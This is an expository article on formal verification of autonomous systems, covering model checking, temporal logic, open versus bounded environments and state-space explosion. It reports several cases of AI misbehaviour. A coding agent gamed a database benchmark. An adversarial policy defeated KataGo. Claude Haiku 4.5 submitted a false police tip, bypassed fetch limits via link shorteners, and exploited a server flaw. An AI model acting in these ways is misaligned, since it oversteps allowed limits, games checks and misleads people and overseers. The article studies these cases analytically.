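# Formal verification of autonomous systems in bounded and open environments

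## What a proof about an autonomous system says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case that a model of the system allows. In the 1960s computer scientists wrote such proofs by hand for small programs. Chip designers now routinely use automated versions, and researchers have extended the methods to autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as one that is told what to achieve and decides for itself how to achieve it. Its designers therefore cannot specify in advance what it will do in each situation, which makes a proof about all situations attractive.

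Two obstacles, which people often confuse, limit such proofs. A model may have more configurations than any computer can examine, since each added robot or variable multiplies the number. The model may also differ from the world in which the system runs, a problem that more computing power cannot fix.

### System, environment and specification

Every result has three parts: a model of the system, S; an environment model, E, which describes everything outside the system that can affect it; and a specification, φ, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. Seshia (2012), in *Sciduction*, writes the claim that joins them as

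S‖E ⊨ φ

The double bar means that S and E run together, and ⊨ means "satisfies", so the formula means that S, running in E, satisfies φ. A verification tool takes S, E and φ as input and returns yes or no.

The modeller chooses where S ends and E begins. If S is the code of a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system, as *Trustworthy AI* (2020) notes; if S is a control system, E might be a model of the physical surroundings that respond to it. The proof relies on assumptions about whatever is outside S. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which presents an architecture for robots in safety-critical work, verifies the component that detects hazards and brings the robot to a safe state. It does not verify the operating system or the container software underneath that component, so its result assumes that both work.

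For example, two robots, A and B, move on a floor divided into a three-by-three grid of square cells. Each robot can stay put or move up, down, left or right, but an action that would take it off the floor leaves it where it is. S is the rule that determines the robots' actions; E is the floor, on which a move carries a robot exactly one cell; and φ is the requirement that the robots never occupy the same cell.

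A state is a complete description of the model at one moment. Here it is the pair of cells the robots occupy, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 states, 9 of which are collisions. A transition is a step from one state to the next that results from the robots' actions. A run is a sequence of states, generally infinite, that begins in an allowed starting state and follows the transitions. The robots may start in any of the 72 collision-free states.

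### "Never" and "eventually"

Specifications of this kind need a language for time. Temporal logic supplies one by adding a few operators to ordinary logic, chiefly G for "always" and F for "at some time". If a and b are the cells of the two robots, the specification reads

G ¬(a = b)

The formula means that at every moment of every run, robot A and robot B are not in the same cell. In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) give a formula of the same form for two computer processes that must never use a shared resource at the same time.

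This is a safety property: something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that robot A at some time reaches the top right corner. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a property P as a set of infinite runs, and a program has the property if all of its runs belong to the set. P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a point of no return:

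σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ. No later behaviour can undo a collision, so a finite beginning of a run is enough to prove a violation. If P is a liveness property, however, every finite beginning can be extended to a run in P. Robot A may still reach the corner however long it has taken, so only an infinite run can violate the requirement, such as one in which A circles forever. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

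Safety and liveness properties are each weak without the other. Two robots that never move satisfy the safety property G ¬(a = b). A liveness property stated with "eventually" sets no deadline. *Safe-ROS* had to state its requirement this way because its model checker cannot express explicit timing, so the formula holds whether the robot responds within a second or after an hour.

### Testing, model checking and theorem proving

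Suppose the robots follow the rule "enter only a cell that is empty now", and both move at the same time. An engineer could test the rule by running the robots, or a simulation of them, and watching for collisions. Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence (quoted in University of Washington course slides, 2014). According to the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, he allowed an exception when the number of possible inputs is finite, because a tester can try them all. But there are soon too many possible runs to try. The two robots have 25 joint actions at each step, so there are about 95 trillion ten-step sequences from a single starting position.

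There are only 81 states, however, and model checking exploits this. Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France independently developed this automatic method in the early 1980s. For a safety property, the checker begins with the starting states and repeatedly adds every state that one transition can reach, testing φ in each, until it finds no new states. When two runs arrive at the same state, the checker needs to follow only one, because both have the same possible futures. On the nine-cell floor, it examines at most 72 × 25 = 1,800 combinations of state and joint action.

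The robots' rule does not meet the specification. Suppose robot A stands at the left end of the middle row and robot B at the right end. The centre cell is empty, so the rule permits both to enter it, and they collide. A run of the model that violates the specification, like this one, is called a counterexample. The same fault can occur in 28 of the 72 collision-free states, those in which the robots stand two steps apart. It is easy to miss on paper because the rule does prevent a more obvious accident, neighbouring robots swapping places. Clarke and colleagues say counterexamples are so useful in debugging that some people use model checking only to find them.

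If the robots take turns, the state must also record whose turn it is, which gives 144 collision-free states with five actions each. A checker can go through all 720 cases and will find no collision. A short argument gives the same result. When the robots are in different cells, the one whose turn it is either stays where it is or enters an empty cell, while the other doesn't move. Every move from a collision-free state therefore leads to a collision-free state, so robots that start in different cells never collide, however long the run.

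The standard way to prove a safety property is with an argument of this form, which shows that a condition holds at the start and that no transition can break it. Theorem proving consists of such arguments, written in a formal logic so that a program can check each step. The argument about turns does not depend on the size of the floor, so it holds for nine million cells as well as for nine. The checker's 720 cases do not cover a four-by-four floor, and Katoen (2013), in *Introduction to Model Checking*, lists this inability to check generalisations among model checking's drawbacks. Theorem proving takes more human labour, since someone has to find the argument, and a failed attempt yields no counterexample. It has nevertheless been used on substantial software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, the core of a general-purpose operating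 system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification.

Both methods are meant to be sound, which means they never classify an unsafe model as safe. A search that stopped after ten steps and reported that the robots were safe would be unsound, because they might collide at the eleventh. Many industrial tools do stop after a fixed number of steps, because this finds errors quickly. Clarke and colleagues note that when such a search finds no counterexample, longer ones may still exist unless the bound is large enough to cover every state the model can reach. A sound method can still raise a false alarm about a safe model.

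### When the floor is slippery

If the floor is slippery, so that a move can carry a robot two cells, the two robots can collide even though they still take turns and follow their rule. For example, A is at the left end of the middle row, B is at the right end, and the centre cell is empty. On its turn, A moves right, as the rule permits, and slides through the centre cell into B.

A guarantee is always relative to E and φ. Nobody has found an error in the proof, and it is still valid for robots that move one cell at a time, but these robots no longer move that way. The thesis *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes the same point about robots that plan with a model of their own actions: a transition can be valid in the model but not describe what happened when the robot acted.

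Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the dependence into a formula. In slightly shortened notation it is

(M ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ A ⇒ (W ⊨ G)

M is the model, and Ĝ is the guarantee proved about it. W is the real system in its surroundings, and G is the corresponding guarantee about that system. A is the assumption that connects the two, which in the example is that a move carries a robot exactly one cell. If A is false, G may still be true, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it. The robots on the wet floor, for example, may still go a whole day without a collision. Such assumptions are common even in careful work. Li and colleagues counted 423 of them in 104 research papers on the control and verification of physical systems.

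Engineers separate verification from validation because a proof depends on φ. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version, in which verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation "Am I building the right product?". A proof that the robots never share a cell is verification. Checking whether their owner wants to prevent anything else is validation, and no proof from φ can settle that question. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe a coding agent whose task was to speed up a key-value database. The agent achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test, because its program regenerated the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that the database must store what its users put in.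 A proof against the same incomplete requirements would not have ruled out this program either.

How much harm bad specifications cause is open to dispute. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist quoted by the blogger egdaylight, says that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, verification addresses only a small part of the problem. Katoen's list of famous failures suggests that it addresses a larger part. The list includes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Katoen attributes the overdoses to a race condition in the control software. A race condition is an error that depends on the order in which simultaneous events happen, much like two robots entering the same empty cell. Exhaustive search is well suited to finding such errors.

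A modeller who is unsure about the floor can replace E with an environment model that allows more than will happen. In one such model, E′, each move carries a robot either one cell or two, and the proof must cover both outcomes. The old rule now fails, with the slide into B as the counterexample. A stricter rule, "move only if the next two cells in that direction are empty or lie beyond the wall", passes by the same argument as before. E′ is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the real floor and usually more. If φ holds in every run of E′, it holds on a wet floor, a dry one and one that is wet in patches, because all their runs are among those of E′. However, a claim that something is possible in E′ may not hold on the real floor. For example, a robot can cross the floor in one move in E′, but not on a dry floor.

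Checking against E′ can produce false alarms. The old rule was safe on a dry floor, but the check rejects it because of a slide that cannot occur there. The stricter rule also forbids some harmless moves. This is a nuisance with nine cells, but for a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, expect an over-approximate model to produce so many spurious error reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

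Over-approximation also covers only the kinds of event that somebody thought to include. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, recounts that on 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The station's designers had not foreseen that the moon would reflect its radar signals when it rose. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would not have helped, because it would have related the program to the designers' model of the sky, which did not include the moon.

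## What makes an environment bounded or open

An environment is bounded if a model of it describes in advance every state, event and effect of an action that can occur. It is open if objects, events or effects can occur that the model does not describe. Because this depends on the model as well as the world, the same environment can be open for one model and bounded for a better one. The sky was open for the model used by the designers at Thule because that model did not include the moon, although any astronomer could have told them when it would rise.

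Leahy and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a robot in an assembly plant. The robot may work on its own, even intelligently, but its surroundings are controlled so strictly that engineers can predict everything it will do. They call such a robot automated rather than autonomous. An autonomous system meets "unknown unknowns", particularly in an environment that its designers did not have in mind, that changes over time, or that the system itself changes. This contrast combines several differences, which affect a proof in different ways.

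### Five separate questions

Environments differ in whether they have finitely many states, but a bounded environment can have infinitely many. Two robots on a nine-cell floor have 81 states, while a tank of water whose temperature can be any number between 0 and 100 °C has infinitely many. The tank is still bounded, and it can be easy to reason about. Suppose a controller reads the temperature every minute and switches the heater on only if the reading is below 80 °C. The water warms by at most 2 °C a minute with the heater on and does not warm with it off. Water that starts at 82 °C or below then never exceeds 82 °C, because the heater runs only in minutes that begin below 80 °C.

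It also matters whether the system has a fixed set of actions. The grid robots have five, and a car can steer, accelerate and brake. A software agent that writes and runs its own programs has no useful list of actions, since each new program is in effect a new action.

Even when the list of actions is fixed, their effects can vary. A move carries a robot one cell on the dry floor but may carry it two on the slippery floor. The modeller also has to consider who else can act. Only the two robots can act on the nine-cell floor, whereas anyone may step into a street.

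Finally, a system may receive symbols or raw sensor data. The grid robots receive two cell numbers, which the model assumes to be correct. A car receives camera images and has to work out from them where things are. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers who search for failures in autonomous systems typically use much simpler inputs, such as the position of the car in front, the wind direction or a patient's blood glucose level. A tester can choose such numbers freely. Camera images are harder to choose, because the next image depends on where the car has just driven. Elimelech and colleagues therefore vary the description of the surroundings and let a simulator generate the images.

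A setting can be bounded in one of these respects and open in another. If the door to the nine-cell floor is unlocked, the cells and the robots' actions stay the same, but a child or a dog may walk in. If the door stays locked and the robots have to find their positions with cameras, the floor and its occupants are still fully described, but there is uncertainty in converting an image to a cell number.

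### Dice, loaded dice and lost dice

A bounded environment can be unpredictable, so unpredictability alone does not make an environment open. Suppose a robot plays a board game and advances its token by the number it throws on a die. Nobody can predict the throw, but the model lists all six outcomes, so a checker can prove that the token never advances more than six squares in one turn. If the die is fair, the model can also give each outcome a probability of 1/6, and the checker can then calculate that two throws add up to twelve with probability 1/36.

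If the die may be loaded, the modeller can list the six outcomes and leave out the probabilities. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The model E′ of the slippery floor was nondeterministic because it allowed a move of one cell or two without specifying how often each happens. Without the probabilities, the modeller can't derive the figure of 1/36, but the proof about six squares still holds.

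Let Ω be the set of outcomes in the model. Chance is a probability distribution over Ω, and nondeterminism is Ω with no distribution. Openness means that an outcome outside Ω can occur. In a model of a dice game, for example, this could be the die rolling under a cupboard and the game stopping.

Adding "anything else" as an outcome completes the list, but the modeller must still specify what can follow that outcome. If anything can follow, the token could end up anywhere and the proof about six squares fails. If the modeller restricts what can follow, the restriction is a new assumption about events that nobody has described. Leahy and colleagues face the same difficulty when they call for a way to model unanticipated scenarios, which would require modelling unknown unknowns.

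### Go has complete rules and too many positions

Size is also different from openness. The board game Go has a vast number of states but is bounded in every respect. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. On each turn, a player can pass or choose from at most 361 placements. The board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. The number of states is larger still, because most rule sets forbid a return to an earlier position, so the state must include the history of the game. The rules fix the effect of every move, there is one opponent, and a program receives the exact position as symbols. If something disturbs the stones, the players put them back, because only moves change the state of the game.

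Strong Go programs nevertheless have serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network, which learned by playing against itself, with a search through possible continuations. The adversary, a second program, trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights, and it could make only legal moves.

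The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. This adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

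In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. KataGo could then beat the existing adversary but not a retrained one. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from the same training programme and tried two further defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each system. In the table, the first three results are from Wang and colleagues and the others are from Tseng and colleagues. The first two results come from the same adversary, and each of the others comes from a different one. The middle column gives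 the amount of search, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

| Defence | Search per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022 network) | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| More of the same training (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| More of the same training (December 2023), different attack | 512 | 91% |
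| Positions from both newer attacks added (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack that won 91% of games exploits the rule against repeated positions. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. All the other attacks in the table are variations on the ring. The variations look much alike to a human player and are about equally hard to defend against, but a network that had learned to resist one often failed against the next.

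The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defence won only 4% when its opponent searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any single attack that does not adapt takes little compute, so defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

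The model of the game contains the complete rules, so none of these losses came from a difference between the model and the real game. An exhaustive search of the model would have found every losing game, but no computer can examine that many states. KataGo appeared in 2019, and after years of public use, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. A bounded environment therefore guarantees only that a completed proof would apply to the real game, not that a system is safe or that anyone can check whether it is.

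Even in Go, the specification is hard to write. Requiring that a program never lose is too strong, because when it plays a copy of itself, one of them normally loses. Tseng and colleagues want a program that never makes a losing blunder a human would avoid. This is a sensible aim, but nobody can yet write it as a formula, because the rules of Go do not define what a human would avoid.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that if robustness is so hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be even harder in open-ended applications. The experiments only partly support this, because the attackers could practise against an unchanging opponent as often as they liked, and most road users are not trying to make a car crash. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But a street presents all the difficulty of the rare combinations that defeated KataGo, as well as events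 that no rule book lists.

### Agents that join and leave

In research on groups of agents, "open" often means, more narrowly, that agents can join and leave during a run, as bidders do in an auction or drones in a swarm. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) studies such systems. In one of its examples, trains share a tunnel and a controller has to ensure that at most one is inside at a time. Each train is outside, entering or in the tunnel, and the controller's signal is green or red. A new train may appear at any moment, but it always starts outside and follows the same template as the others.

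The model describes everything that any train can do, although nobody knows in advance how many trains will come. Kouvaros and colleagues use a single template for simplicity and note that their results extend to any finite number of templates. They also prove that, because the number of agents is unlimited, no algorithm can decide every question about such systems. This limits what can be computed, but by the definition above, the tunnel is still bounded as long as every arrival fits a template. A train that breaks down in the tunnel fits, because the template lets a train wait there indefinitely, but a train that passes a red signal or a maintenance worker who walks in does not.

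### A web browser as one action among a few

Software agents can have only a few possible actions but effects that nobody can fully list. A language model that works through software tools may have only a few actions, such as reading a file, opening a webpage, and filling in and submitting a form. But what happens after it submits a form depends on who runs the page and what they do with the answers.

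Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case of this kind. The company had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July 2026 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip describing a made-up sighting near the scene. The site's records show the tip marked as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

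Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Software can recognise most of the prohibited actions fairly easily. Whether a message is destructive is harder to recognise because it depends on the message's effect, and so on who reads it. A false tip does no damage to a website, but it could send a detective to the wrong street.

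A property that mentions only an agent's actions is much easier to guarantee than one that depends on their effects. An engineer could block all form submissions in the browser tool and verify the blocking code without modelling the web, but the agent could then not use a form to book a table or search a library catalogue. A property such as "never misleads anyone" would allow those tasks, but proving it would require a description of every page and every reader.

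Restrictions on tools can also fail if they depend on software that somebody else runs. Anthropic's report describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches webpages. In another case it describes, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. The list of tools stayed the same, but one of them now let the model take new actions on another machine.

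### Can anyone list the variables of a street?

Seshia and colleagues argue that urban driving is open in a deeper way, because in rush-hour city traffic it may be impossible even to define all the variables in a car's environment precisely, let alone all the behaviours. They compare it with device drivers and cache-coherence protocols, two long-standing successes of verification. A cache-coherence protocol keeps the copies of data that several processors hold consistent, and the rest of the computer can affect it only through a fixed interface. A model that lets any permitted message arrive at any time therefore covers everything the other components might do, even if the modeller knows nothing else about them.

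If they are right, over-approximation cannot solve the problem by itself, because a modeller cannot widen the range of a variable the model does not contain. E′ could replace "one cell" with "one cell or two" because the original model already had a variable for the distance a robot moves.

A car's sensors can also be treated as a fixed interface. A colour camera with a million pixels and 256 levels for each of three colours can produce 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different images, a finite number with more than seven million digits. A model in which any image may follow any other includes everything the camera could record, but it also allows the camera to show an empty road while a lorry stands in front of the car. No controller that ever drives forward can be proved safe in such a model. The modeller therefore needs to describe how images depend on the objects in the street, which brings back the original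 problem of listing those objects.

A more promising reply is that a model needs only the variables that bear on the specification. Elimelech and colleagues define an environment in this way, as the external parameters that can affect either the system's run or the specification. The colour of a shop's awning usually affects neither. Similarly, Seshia and colleagues themselves suggest looking for assumptions about the environment that guarantee the specification and that the car can check as it drives. Their example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from any other object while it moves. This requirement covers a mattress or an escaped cow without describing either.

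The reply is partly right. The specification mentions only distance, but whether the car keeps its distance depends on many other things, including its brakes, the road's grip and the movements of everyone nearby. Even in this simple example, Seshia and colleagues assume that the car also tracks traffic lights, the number and speed of surrounding vehicles, whether humans are driving them, and those drivers' likely intentions and driving style.

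A modeller can replace some of these lists with a bound on the quantity that the listed conditions affect. A proof that assumes only a minimum level of road grip covers rain, oil, wet leaves and causes that nobody has thought of, as long as grip stays above that minimum. Somebody still has to justify the minimum, and the car has to detect when grip falls below it. Seshia and colleagues report that they could extract such assumptions in simple cases, but that the method needed more research to become practical. An object that the sensors miss is a harder case, because the car then has no distance to check against a bound.

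The reply is much weaker for requirements that do not reduce to a few physical quantities. Whether a car meets the requirement "Do not obstruct the emergency services" may depend on a hose across the road, a police officer's gesture or a crowd outside a building, and nobody can list every such factor in advance. Whether a street counts as bounded therefore depends on the specification as well as on the street. The argument about unlisted variables is a strong objection to a proof that a car behaves acceptably in a city, but a weaker one to a proof that it keeps two metres away from whatever it detects.

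### Six settings compared

Settings also differ in what keeps them bounded. In Go, the rules define what counts as an event, so anything that breaks them is not part of the game. A robot warehouse depends on fences and staff. Traffic law keeps cyclists and pedestrians off motorways most of the time, and a developer can restrict a car to motorways as part of its operational design domain, the declared conditions in which it is meant to drive. But a driver whose car has broken down may still walk along the carriageway. The comparison below assumes that aircraft collision avoidance uses a cockpit system that advises the pilot how to steer clear of other aircraft.

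| Setting | Finite states? | Fixed actions? | Known effects? | Fixed list of other agents? | Symbols or raw data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team of robots on a grid | Yes | Yes | Yes, by assumption | Yes | Symbols |
| Go | Yes, but far too many to search | Yes, at most 361 placements and a pass | Yes, by the rules | Yes, one opponent | Symbols |
| Fenced warehouse | Only if the model divides the floor into cells | Yes | Mostly; wheels slip and loads fall | Yes, until a person enters | Often both, from floor markers and range sensors |
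| Aircraft collision avoidance | No; distances and speeds vary continuously | Yes, a short list of advice | Roughly; a pilot may respond late or not at all | No, but the main types are known | Mostly measured numbers, such as distance and altitude |
| Motorway | No | Yes: steer, accelerate, brake | Roughly; grip varies | No; mostly vehicles, sometimes people, animals or debris | Raw data |
| City street | No | Yes: steer, accelerate, brake | Partly; much depends on how people react | No, and not every type is known | Raw data |

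## How the number of states grows and how verifiers cope

Of these six settings, only Go and the team of robots on a grid are bounded in every respect. The robots follow much simpler rules than Go players, but adding a few more robots makes the search as hopeless as it is in Go.

If each of N agents can be in k local states, the team can be in up to kᴺ joint states, because any state of one agent can occur with any state of the others. Two robots had 9² = 81 joint states on the nine-cell floor, and would have 400² = 160,000 on a floor of 20 × 20 cells. If each robot has five actions, the team also has 5ᴺ joint actions, and an exhaustive check has to consider each of them in each joint state.

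| Robots | Joint positions | Joint actions | Combinations to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160,000 | 25 | 4 million |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10⁷ | 125 | 8 × 10⁹ |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 3,125 | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 7 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 78,125 | 1.3 × 10²³ |

A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need eight seconds for three robots, about a year for five and four million years for seven. Each additional robot multiplies the work by 2,000, so a computer a thousand times faster could not handle one more robot in the same time. These figures count only the robots' positions. If the model also records whether each robot is carrying a parcel, seven robots have 2⁷ = 128 times as many states. This exponential growth in the number of states is called the state-space explosion.

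Not every combination of local states can occur. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015), which describes a model checker for multi-agent systems, distinguishes the possible states, meaning all combinations of local states, from the reachable ones, which the system can get to from a starting state. For example, *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) models robots that each move along their own track. A robot's position, its sensor reading and two yes-or-no flags give 8 × 8 × 2 × 2 = 256 local states, so two robots have 65,536 possible joint states, but only 201 are reachable. Ignoring unreachable states hardly helps on the 20 × 20 floor, where about 95% of all joint positions are reachable if seven robots take turns and may start in any seven different cells.

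### Short descriptions of enormous models

Modellers describe the states with variables instead of listing each one. Nine binary variables can identify any of 400 cells, so 63 describe the positions of seven robots, and an eighth robot adds only nine more. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring the complexity of verification against the size of this compact description, since that is what a tool receives.

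Some verification questions are about strategy, such as whether two robots can together ensure that a parcel arrives, whatever a third robot does. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a standard language for such questions. If the agents can observe everything, checking an ATL formula takes time polynomial in the number of states. But the same problem is complete for exponential time in the size of a compact description of the system, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in that size. If the agents see only part of the state and act on what they currently observe, the problem is complete for P^NEXP, a class at least as hard as exponential time. This result corrects an earlier classification.

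If agents that see only part of the state can also remember everything they have observed, no algorithm can answer every ATL question about them, even when their world has finitely many states. The right action for these agents may depend on the entire history, which can be arbitrarily long, whereas an agent that sees the whole state needs no memory to pursue a simple goal. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) treats partial observation with memory as the realistic case for agents built on large language models, because they do not see each other's internal reasoning. The two studies of multi-agent verification that it covers avoid the difficulty by modelling the whole system as a single thread.

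Checking that robots never collide is easier because the rule they follow is already fixed, so nobody has to find a strategy. The main problem for such properties is the number of states, which several techniques reduce.

### Storing sets instead of states

A short formula can describe a very large set. For example, "A and B are in different cells" describes 159,600 of the 160,000 joint positions of two robots. A binary decision diagram stores such a formula as a flow chart. Each node tests one binary digit, with one arrow for 0 and another for 1, and every path ends at "yes" or "no". All paths test the digits in the same order, and the software merges identical parts of the chart and removes tests that don't affect the answer.

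A model checker can then run its usual search on whole sets of states at once. In each round, it combines the diagram of the states found so far with a second diagram that describes the transitions, producing a diagram of all the successors. This gives the same answer as searching the states one by one.

However, the diagrams can grow exponentially, and their size depends on the order of the tests. Suppose a diagram checks whether A and B have the same cell number, where each number has n binary digits. If it tests the first digit of A, then the first digit of B, then the second digit of each, and so on, a path can end at the first mismatch, and the diagram has 3n + 2 nodes. If it tests all of A's digits before any of B's, it needs a separate branch for every possible cell of A, for a total of 3 × 2ⁿ − 1 nodes. With 20 digits, the first order needs 62 nodes and the second needs 3,145,727.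 For some functions, such as the middle digit of the product of two numbers, every order gives an exponentially large diagram.

### Why 25 prisoners are harder than 120 children

In 2015 Lomuscio and colleagues tested MCMAS, which uses these diagrams, on several puzzles. In one, children can see mud on each other's foreheads but not their own, and they have to work out from each other's answers whether they are muddy. In another, a warden takes one randomly chosen prisoner a day to a room with a light, and the prisoners can use only this light to establish that they have all been there. In a third, a general whose horses are slower than the king's has to race them in an order that lets him win more races than he loses. The table gives the fastest and slowest results from four methods of ordering the variables.

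| Puzzle | Boolean variables | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 muddy children | 213 | 7 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 120 muddy children | 615 | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 25 prisoners | 196 | 1.7 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 35 horses | 177 | 9 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 40 horses | 197 | 4 minutes | Unfinished after 24 hours |

Models with 40 children, 25 prisoners or 40 horses all need about 200 variables, but the times range from seven seconds to more than a day, so the number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Lomuscio and colleagues explain that MCMAS can handle so many children because each child has few states. They also found that 40 horses can take less time than 35, which they attribute to the larger model's greater "structural regularity", which makes operations on the diagrams more efficient. But this regularity helps only with a suitable variable order, since the method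 that was fastest for 35 horses failed to finish 40.

Tools have improved since then. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) compares two versions of its own checker on a model of counters. The version that lists states individually took more than 27 hours for almost 500,000 states, while the one that uses decision diagrams handled over 3 million in less than an hour and a half.

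The specification can also account for most of the verification time. In another test, processes compete for a shared resource, and the tools check whether each process has a strategy to avoid waiting forever. With six processes there are only 257 states, but an extension of MCMAS took 60,851 seconds, nearly 17 hours. The new checker took 21 seconds. Both tools convert the formula into an automaton and then solve a game between the process and the others, but the new one uses smaller automata and a faster algorithm for the game. On a model with about 1,000 states, however, the new checker could not build the automaton for a formula with 19 nested conditions.

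*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied model checking to language-model agents that share resources and send each other messages. A language model wrote a coordination protocol, a model checker searched it for faults, and the language model used any counterexample to repair it. All 48 protocols, for teams of three to seven agents, eventually passed. They ranged from 30 states to 7.7 million, and each check took less than a minute. The number of agents did not determine how hard a protocol was to check. Five agents with 12 message channels can be harder to check than seven that share only locks, because messages can arrive in many different orders.

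These models are manageable partly because they cover only the coordination steps and limit how many messages can wait in a channel. Xia and colleagues also ran the protocols with real language models. In a direct comparison, 31.1% of runs got stuck with unchecked protocols and 14.1% with checked ones. They attribute the deadlocks that remained in their main experiment to agents taking steps out of order, which the formal model did not allow.

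### Skipping equivalent cases

If robots are interchangeable, a state with robot A in the left corner and robot B in the right is equivalent to the state with the two swapped. Symmetry reduction keeps one state from each set of equivalent states. Seven interchangeable robots can trade places in 7! = 5,040 ways, so the 1.6 × 10¹⁸ joint positions shrink to about 3 × 10¹⁴ collision-free arrangements, which is still far too many to list.

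Symmetry reduction gives the right answer for requirements that treat all robots alike, such as "no two robots ever share a cell". It fails for requirements that single out one robot, such as "robot A reaches the charger first". It also reduces the number of states by less if the robots differ, even if they differ only in their place in a fixed order of turns. Swapping two robots then changes who moves next, so only the seven rotations of the order leave the model unchanged, and the reduction falls from a factor of 5,040 to 7.

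Partial-order reduction removes a different kind of duplication, the many orders in which independent moves can happen. Suppose seven robots are far apart and each makes one move, one robot at a time. There are 5,040 possible orders, which together pass through 2⁷ = 128 states, but all end in the same state. A checker that follows a single order visits only eight states. The result is valid if the specification does not depend on the order of those moves or on what is true at the next step. The checker must also not postpone a robot's move forever. If it always let robot A drive in circles first, it would miss a collision that occurs when robot B sets off.

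The saving disappears when the robots are close together, because A's move may block B's. It also disappears when all robots move simultaneously, because there are no alternative orders to skip.

### Leaving five robots out of the model

Abstraction merges many states into one by leaving out details. The smaller model has a transition between two merged states if the original has a transition from any state in the first to any state in the second. It is therefore an over-approximation, so any safety property that holds in it also holds in the original. Choosing which details to leave out is difficult, and counterexample-guided refinement automates the choice.

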